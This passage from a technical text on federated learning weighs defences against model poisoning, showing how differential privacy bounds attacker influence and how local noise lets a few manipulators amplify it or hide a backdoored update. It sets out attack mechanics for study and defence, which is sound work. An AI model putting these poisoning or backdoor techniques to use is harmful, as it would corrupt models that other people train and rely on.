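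CARVY-FL's first step also requires the aggregator to see every participant's update, so the method does not solve the privacy problem. Random grouping could work with secure aggregation throughout, since it doesn't require inspecting individual updates, but a sum over five participants hides each update much less well than a sum over 100. Voting also scales poorly with the number of attackers. To outvote 1,000 compromised phones in separate groups, an operator would need to train more than 2,000 models and run all of them on every input.

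### Differential privacy as a defence against poisoning

Participant-level differential privacy limits how much any one participant can change the finished model, which also limits how much harm it can do. Suppose a model would misread a certain sign with probability $p$ if $c$ malicious participants stayed away. If the whole training process is differentially private at $\varepsilon$, ignoring the small $\delta$, their presence can raise that probability to at most

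$$e^{c\varepsilon}\,p$$

If $p$ is 1% and $\varepsilon$ is 1, one attacker can raise $p$ to at most 2.7%, and three can raise it to at most 20%. With five, the limit exceeds 100%, so it is no longer useful. The guarantee therefore covers only a few attackers, and only at values of $\varepsilon$ that usually reduce accuracy a lot. Clipping and noise may still weaken an attack more than the formula guarantees, as Sun and colleagues found with noise too weak for a meaningful privacy guarantee.

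Lycklama and colleagues expect noise to help most against backdoors on rare inputs, which size limits do not stop. A model learns such a backdoor by memorising it, as it does any unusual example, and differential privacy restricts memorisation. This also hurts honest participants with unusual data, because the model learns less from them.

Record-level noise offers much less protection. A malicious participant can leave it out, so it limits only outsiders who insert a few poisoned records into an honest participant's data.

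### Noise that helps a manipulator

When each participant adds its own noise, the noise can make an attack easier. Consider a survey in which everyone holds a 0 or a 1 and reports it truthfully with a probability of $e^{\varepsilon}/(1+e^{\varepsilon})$, or the opposite otherwise. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, people tell the truth only 52.5% of the time. The aggregator corrects for the false reports when it estimates the average:

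$$\hat{x} = \frac{\bar{y} - 0.475}{0.525 - 0.475}$$

Here $\bar{y}$ is the share of reports that are 1. Dividing by 0.05 magnifies every report about 20 times. If all 10,000 people hold a 0 but 100 of them ignore the procedure and always report 1, the estimate rises from about 0% to about 10.5%. Without the noise, the same 100 people could raise it only to 1%. The aggregator cannot reject their reports, because an honest person with a 0 also reports 1 almost half the time.

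Cheu, Smith and Ullman showed in *Manipulation Attacks in Local Differential Privacy* (2019) that this weakness is general. Attackers gain more influence as the privacy guarantee gets stronger or the number of possible answers grows, and even if they are a small share of the participants, they can completely hide the honest participants' data.

The same happens with model updates. Suppose honest participants clip their updates to a size of 1 and add noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each of a million parameters. The noise in each update then has a total size of about 1,000, so a manipulator can leave out the noise and send a harmful update of size 1,000 that looks normal in size. Averaging cancels much of the honest participants' noise but not the harmful update. RING, the backdoor attack described earlier, hides among noisy updates in a similar way. Hasan's class of "differential privacy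 attacks" would be clearer if it referred to attacks like these, which exploit the protection itself.

Validity proofs provide little help here, because any size limit that honest participants can meet must leave room for their noise.
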